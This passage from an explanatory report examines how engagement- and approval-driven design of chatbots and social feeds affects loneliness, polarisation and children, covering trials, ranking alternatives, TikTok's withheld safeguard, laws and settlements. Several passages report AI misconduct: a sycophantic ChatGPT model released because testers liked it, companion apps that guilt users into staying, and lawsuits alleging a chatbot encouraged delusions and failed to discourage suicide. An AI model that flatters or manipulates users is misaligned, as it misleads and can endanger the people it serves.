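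These effects may be tiny. With about 6,000 people in each group, even a difference of 0.04 SD would be statistically significant. Like the studies that pay people to deactivate Facebook, the experiment tested a whole product, so it can't show whether sycophancy caused the effects. Also, people who would never have confided in a chatbot may react differently from those who seek one out.

Other trials found little effect in either direction. University of British Columbia researchers asked first-semester students to text either a chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among those who texted a student, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that it fell by about 2 per cent among those who texted the chatbot, the same as among students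 who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The researcher Ruo-Ning Li suggests that people also need to give support, which they can't do with a chatbot.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with the games, and four weeks later the games had proved more habit-forming. This gives some reason to doubt that companions are unusually addictive, though the trial had too few participants to detect a small effect.

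### Benefits, and who gets them

Some people feel less lonely after talking to a chatbot. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) tested different versions of a chatbot in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Knowledge at Wharton reports that an unhelpful version had no effect on loneliness and a helpful but unemotional one reduced it slightly. Talking to a friendly, empathetic one for 15 minutes reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. The benefit appeared again when people had such a conversation every day for a week.

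This can be true even if a month of daily conversations makes people lonelier. A chat may relieve loneliness for an evening while making the person a little less likely to ring a friend, as Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov. The effect also depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. A student who talks to a chatbot while surrounded by other new students gives up a chance to meet them, but a housebound person at two in the morning may give up nothing. Nearly 1,000 older people in New York tried a chatbot in a pilot programme that reported a fall in loneliness, though a pilot of this kind can't show how they would have felt without it.

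People with the fewest alternatives to a chatbot don't always benefit most from using one. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. This is a correlation, and the troubles that led them to seek support could explain it. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophancy did not have larger effects on people with weaker social networks.

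### Subscriptions and advertising

Chatbot companies can argue that they lack the motive of an ad-funded feed, which earns more from each extra minute of use. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent. The company has $17 left after 300 replies and $5 after 1,500, so it would make more if the person got a good answer and logged off.

But the company also needs subscribers to renew, so it has a reason to seek their approval and regular visits even if it doesn't want long sessions. ChatGPT carried no ads in April 2025, yet its developer still released a sycophantic model because users in a test had liked it. A companion app can also keep subscribers by making them feel guilty about leaving. A company may tune free versions to attract future subscribers or, if they carry ads, to hold people's attention.

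### Allegations of severe harm

Trials that report averages can miss severe harm to a few people, and researchers could not ethically expose vulnerable people to a chatbot they expected to harm them. Some lawsuits allege such harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups. To connect these cases to training on user approval or usage, the states would need internal company evidence of how OpenAI tuned the models involved and what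 its tests found.

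## Can feeds be ranked for something other than engagement?

A company that stopped ranking its feed by engagement would need another rule for ordering posts. Lawmakers often favour chronological order, but Moehring and colleagues argue that it rewards accounts that post constantly and that platforms have better options than either that or today's feeds. A platform could keep personal recommendations but score posts by users' survey answers, the topics users ask for, experts' ratings of the source, approval from opposing groups, or whether people still use the service months later. Each of these measures is also a proxy, so people could learn to raise their scores on it without making the feed better.

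### Other ways to score a post

The table gives invented predictions for three posts. The engagement scores for the photograph and the angry claim come from the earlier example with a reply weight of 10.

| Predicted score (0 to 1) | Friend's holiday photograph | Angry claim about a local election | Newspaper's guide to the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| "Worth my time" in a survey | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
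| Quality of the source | No rating | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Approval by left-wing readers | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Approval by right-wing readers | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A platform can survey a small sample of people about whether a post was worth their time, then train a model to predict everyone else's answers, just as it predicts likes. The predicted answer can replace engagement in the ranking formula or be added to it. If the platform adds the survey score to the engagement score, the photograph ranks above the angry claim when the survey score's weight is above 0.63. Mark Zuckerberg gave a reason to do this in a 2018 note that Moehring and colleagues quote. He wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". But people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and posters could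 learn to invent heart-warming stories that readers rate highly.

Moehring and colleagues also argue that some kinds of engagement, such as a long comment or a purchase, are better signals than a like. But Facebook's experience after 2018 shows the risk of relying on comments.

Feeds can be ranked by the topics users say they want. For example, a user could ask for more gardening and less politics, and a language model would score each post by how well it fits that request. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to be required to offer such controls and honour them. But someone could get round the controls by adding gardening talk to a political post, and users may ask for subjects they think they should read about, then scroll past them.

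A platform can rank news using outside experts' ratings of outlets. These ratings are hard for an unknown site to fake, but a highly rated outlet can still publish a weak story, and a propagandist with enough money can buy a respected newspaper. Most posts are not journalism, so the platform also needs a way to rank other posts, such as holiday photographs.

Bridging favours posts that opposing groups both value. One simple method uses the lower of the two groups' scores, which gives the photograph 0.60, the guide 0.50 and the angry claim 0.10. An average would give the claim 0.45, because enthusiasm on one side would offset rejection on the other. X uses a form of bridging to decide which user-written corrections, called Community Notes, to show under posts. People could game bridging with accounts that pose as supporters of the other side. It can also go wrong without cheating, since both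 sides may enjoy an attack on an unpopular minority, or dislike an accurate report that embarrasses them.

Retention takes longest to measure. A user of a short-video app may see 400 videos a day, or 12,000 in a month, and the platform then learns only whether that person still uses the app. It cannot easily tell which videos made the difference. Teams therefore look for early behaviour that predicts retention, which is itself only a proxy for how much users value the app. A company can also raise retention by using streaks and notifications, or by making users feel guilty about leaving.

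### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues tested several of these ideas in the browser-extension experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. They chose three new ranking algorithms from a competition, with help from a panel of judges, and added two of their own. Each of the five new rankings went to one in seven participants, and the remaining two in seven kept the platforms' own order.

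| Ranking | How it changed the feed | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative view | No significant change |
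| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones likely to interest supporters of both parties | No significant change |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources of varied politics, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

In the two rankings that only reordered posts, software from Google scored each text for the relevant qualities. The version that also demoted toxic posts used this formula:

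Score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Both versions moved a typical post by about 30 per cent of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. For Diverse Approval, a language model estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed at least 3 for both, and priority went to the posts whose lower score was highest. The researchers did not systematically check these estimates.

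The team also found a case of Goodhart's law before anyone had tried to game the rankings. They had planned to reward nuance, but dropped the nuance score when they saw that it mostly measured comment length. If a platform had used that score for everyone, people would soon have started writing longer comments.

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because participants felt warmer towards the other party and partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found on X, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

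Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Well-being, empathy for the other side and support for political violence did not change significantly. Knowledge of the news did not improve either, even among people whose feeds contained more news.

The result on polarisation is encouraging but not secure. The researchers chose their outcomes and decided to combine the five rankings before they began, so they could not pick the most flattering result afterwards. But they planned to examine ten main outcomes, and if the rankings had affected none of them and the ten were independent, there would still be a 40 per cent chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. All five rankings pointed towards less polarisation, but they were compared with the same control group, so the five results are not independent. If that group happened to become more polarised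 for some other reason, all five rankings would appear to reduce polarisation.

Only 3,739 people, or 40 per cent of the final sample, completed the last survey, although those who dropped out did not differ measurably between groups. The survey took place in January 2025, about three to four months after most of the rankings had started, so it provides little evidence of how a year with such a feed would affect people.

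### What users made of the new rankings

The researchers also asked whether people had recently felt a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. A combined score for these experiences worsened by 0.038 SD. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline, lowering the score by 0.068 and 0.064 SD. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, suggests that the rankings needed more testing with users, or that news about the other side is depressing.

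People may therefore like a feed less even as it makes them slightly less hostile. The ranking that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones did not significantly worsen people's experience, and it reduced polarisation about as much as adding news did. It looks like the best of the five, but the study was too small to distinguish them reliably. After the election, people got more enjoyment from the Bluesky feed that limited extreme accounts, which also suggests that making a feed calmer doesn't have to make it worse.

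Average use fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X, although Diverse Approval reduced time on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could do better for society without losing business. X's own ranking may be a poor way to maximise time spent, or may be designed for other aims. But the extension recorded use only on computers, and people who spent longer on X there might have spent less time on it on their phones.

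Some of the team are now building GreenEarth, which will offer similar feeds to Bluesky users. It could show whether people choose such feeds freely.

### Agreement and accuracy

A ranking that reduces division may not make anyone better informed, because people who agree can still be wrong. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a 2026 experiment that measured both accuracy and polarization. In its first stage, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, upvoted, downvoted or ignored 72 short posts on six topics, including religion, social media regulation and forecasts about society.

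The researchers used these votes to build feeds for 1,000 other people. Each participant stated their beliefs, read feeds of three posts, and stated their beliefs again. They got one of five kinds of feed:

- random posts
- posts that had drawn the most engagement of any kind
- posts that people on the participant's own political side had approved of
- posts that both liberals and conservatives had approved of
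- posts that the researchers expected to make the group's beliefs more accurate

The feed of posts approved by the participant's own side left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other feed. The bridging feed increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics. The feed designed for accuracy improved people's factual judgements compared with the random and engagement-based feeds.

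Participants also rated the posts from their own side as more "insightful". This is a problem for platforms that plan to replace clicks with surveys, because people can sincerely report that they learned something from a feed that misled them. A survey could include a few questions of fact, but posters might then learn to tailor their posts to those questions.

The experiment shows that a small selection of posts can shift what people say right afterwards. It used short feeds without posts from friends. The team called its third feed "personalised engagement", but it relied on approval from one side, whereas a real engagement-based feed also counts angry replies. The accuracy ranking would be the hardest to use in practice, because a platform has to rank a rumour within minutes, while researchers can choose questions with known answers or wait to see whether a forecast comes true.

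### A campaign that kept people up

A company can also keep its engagement-based ranking and add a measure to protect users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Shilei Luo, Song Yao and Dennis Zhang, shows how this can backfire. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a random 10 per cent of users, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from a control group.

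About 18 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. During the campaign week, the treatment group used the app 14.75 per cent more between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18 per cent more overall. The difference in total use faded after about six weeks, but night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks after the campaign.

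The researchers think the algorithm had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity entertainment. It rarely showed them any, so it collected no data that would correct the estimate. The campaign then showed them a clip featuring a celebrity, and they responded. The data recorded that they had watched the clip, but not that its message was to stop watching. The algorithm's next update used those responses, and it kept recommending related videos after the campaign ended.

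The changes in people's feeds partly fit this account. Games rose from 3.92 to about 4.07 per cent of recommended videos. The shares of anime and sport also rose, while those of books and current affairs fell. Categories that had previously appeared in the feeds of celebrity fans tended to gain most. People spent no more time watching live broadcasts, which the campaign's ranking change did not affect, and people who never opened the app at night spent no more time on it overall.

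The platform assigned users at random, so the rise in use is convincing, but the explanation for it is less certain. Relative to its earlier share, celebrity entertainment gained less than half as much as games. If people watch more gaming videos at two in the morning than at noon, the extra night-time use alone could have changed the mix of videos watched. A week of late nights may also have formed a habit. The researchers estimate that night-time use nearly doubled among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, which is a large effect for one clip of under thirty seconds.

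The platform could test this explanation by repeating the campaign and excluding the responses of half the treated users from the algorithm's training data. If use returned to normal only among those users, the algorithm's learning from responses would be the cause. Excluding such data would then be an easy safeguard for any similar campaign. The platform could also subtract points for predicted viewing at night, so that its ranking no longer worked against its message.

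### TikTok's control group

A company may know of a safer ranking and still hesitate to use it for everyone. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop it from inundating people with repetitive, potentially harmful topics, according to Axios' *TikTok pressed by senators over experiment that withheld safety measures* (2026). But it switched the safeguard off for 10 per cent of its American users, about 15 million people. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the test in August 2026 from a confidential 2023 company document. The document, quoted by its reporter Carville in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (2026), described the decision as a balance between safety and "the ability to measure impact on DAU", or daily active users.

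The control group included children. TikTok assigned 16-year-old Chase Nasca to it in January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month. The company later reviewed the more than 7,500 videos he had viewed in his last two weeks. It found that 73 per cent had themes of sadness or personal struggles and 10 per cent broke its rules on normalising suicide or self-harm, according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026).

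Nobody can tell from one case whether the safeguard would have saved him. But if TikTok had assigned the safeguard at random across millions of people, it could have measured how much the safeguard reduced both such viewing and overall use of the app.

New York's attorney general added the experiment to a lawsuit against TikTok in October 2026. In a court filing, the company confirmed that some users may keep "the original experience" during tests but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*). The state also alleges that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, safety tools that did nothing. One was allegedly a version of "Algo Refresh", which people use to reset their recommendations and escape unwanted videos (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety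 feature in experiment, New York alleges*). These claims have not yet gone to trial.

### Year-long tests with public results

TikTok's control group was a holdout group. Moehring and colleagues want the law to require platforms to run year-long holdouts continuously, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. Platforms would also have to publish the measures they use to judge the teams that design their feeds. A team would have less reason to chase a quick rise in clicks if it knew its company would report users' well-being after a year.

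Longer tests can lead to a different conclusion about a product. A one-week test of the sleep reminders would have shown a rise in total use. Two months later that rise had disappeared, but the rise in night-time use remained. A holdout also measures the combined effect of many changes. A company might make 200 changes in a year, each too small to cause measurable harm, and find that together they had made people sleep less.

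The TikTok case shows that the rules need an exception for safeguards. People in a holdout normally don't get new features, which does them no harm if the feature is a brighter notification badge but might if it is a protection against videos about suicide. A company could introduce safeguards for all children at once, test them only on adults, and stop the test as soon as one group was clearly worse off, as doctors do in medical trials.

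The control group could also be far smaller. By the usual statistical standards, 15 million people are enough to detect a change in use of less than 0.001 SD, and 150,000 are enough to detect a change of 0.01 SD, which is already very small. A company would learn little about rare outcomes such as self-harm from the smaller group, but it could measure how many harmful videos people saw.

Even a good holdout would miss most system-wide effects, because its members would still read posts written for the new ranking.

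### Laws on how feeds work

Australia has gone furthest towards changing the default feed for everyone. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, its government is moving ahead with a plan for platforms to show people a chronological feed unless they opt into an algorithmic one. The case for the plan rests partly on evidence that engagement-based ranking amplifies hostility, such as the audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues.

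If algorithmic feeds were off by default, people would probably spend less time scrolling, as they did in the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram. But those participants could not simply switch back, whereas in Australia the heaviest users, who tend to prefer algorithmic feeds, would probably opt in. The Facebook results also suggest that people would see fewer uncivil posts but more posts from untrustworthy sources. Existing users' political attitudes would probably change little. The default could matter more for new users, because on X, switching the algorithm on changed opinions but switching it off did not.

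The effect would be larger on an app such as TikTok, where people mainly watch strangers. The nearest evidence comes from India, where random recommendations cut use of a similar app by 35 per cent. Moehring and colleagues point out that a platform without a "follow" button could not build a feed from followed accounts.

After a national change, researchers could also detect system-wide effects by comparing what Australian politicians and publishers post with what their counterparts post in a similar country that kept the old default.

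American states have concentrated on children. Legislators in 35 states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024, Moehring and colleagues report. More than a dozen became law, and companies challenged many of them in court. New York and California both passed laws in 2024 that require a parent's consent before platforms give children feeds based on their personal data. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the attorney general finalises the rules proposed in September 2025. That month, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from children by default.

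The main experiments on ranking studied adults, so they are only a rough guide to these laws' effects. Children would probably use the apps less, and those who wanted a particular kind of video could search for it, as some users in India did. Moehring and colleagues would instead require platforms to give children a feed designed for their long-term benefit, and to use an unpersonalised feed only where they don't know enough to provide that.

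The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. Users have to choose that feed, so the rule should have less effect than changing the default would. The European Commission has also used the act against design features. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the law. TikTok can contest this view before any final ruling.

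The Commission also doubted that TikTok's screen-time tools worked, and the company's own test supports this. A prompt after 60 minutes cut average use from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024). There is much less evidence on endless scrolling or automatic playback alone, because most experiments change the ranking or remove the whole app.

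The US Congress has not settled on a national rule. In June 2026, the House of Representatives passed a child safety bill without a "duty of care", a requirement to take reasonable care to prevent harms such as depression and compulsive use. A Senate committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act, which contains that duty, on 5 August, but Reddick reported later that month that the Senate's bill was unlikely to pass in the current session. A duty of care would leave companies to work out which designs cause harm, and courts could use published holdout results to check their conclusions.

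### Verdicts and settlements

Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for design. In the first half of 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over a woman's addiction to social media and awarded her millions of dollars. Such a verdict is compatible with the very small average effects found in studies that pay adults to leave a platform, because a jury decides whether a product harmed one person, who may have been far more vulnerable than most. A jury also considers the whole design, so its verdict cannot show how much of the harm came from ranking by engagement.

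A larger case ended without a verdict, so an appeal court will have no ruling to review. Meta settled with 52 attorneys general on 26 August 2026, during a trial over claims that it had designed addictive products for children, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports that the company agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

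Meta will also change its apps for people under 18. *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (Kovac, 2026) reports that they will have a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram. *Meta will pay $18 billion for teen safety* (Rao, 2026) reports that other defaults will restrict features such as Reels and Stories at certain times of day. These measures limit when and how long teenagers use the apps, but an engagement-based ranking could still choose what they see.

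The daily limit's effect will depend on how easily teenagers can get past it. TikTok's prompt had almost no effect, while the adults who chose their own limits in the Digital Addiction experiment cut their screen time by about 16 per cent. A strict limit would mainly affect the heaviest users. For example, if one teenager uses the apps for four hours a day and three others use them for one hour each, their average is 105 minutes. A strict two-hour limit would halve the first teenager's use and leave the others' unchanged, lowering the average to 75 minutes.

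Teenagers who reach the limit can open another app, as people did when John List paid them to cut back on Facebook. The settlement partly addresses this by making $5.3 billion of Meta's payment depend on whether rivals adopt similar measures. Carville and Mekelburg say these rivals are TikTok and Snap, while Rao names TikTok and YouTube. TikTok agreed in September to pay up to $300 million to settle a similar case in Alabama, but other states' cases against it continue. If the main platforms adopted the same limits, teenagers who logged off would be less likely to miss what their friends were doing, since many of those friends would have to log off too.
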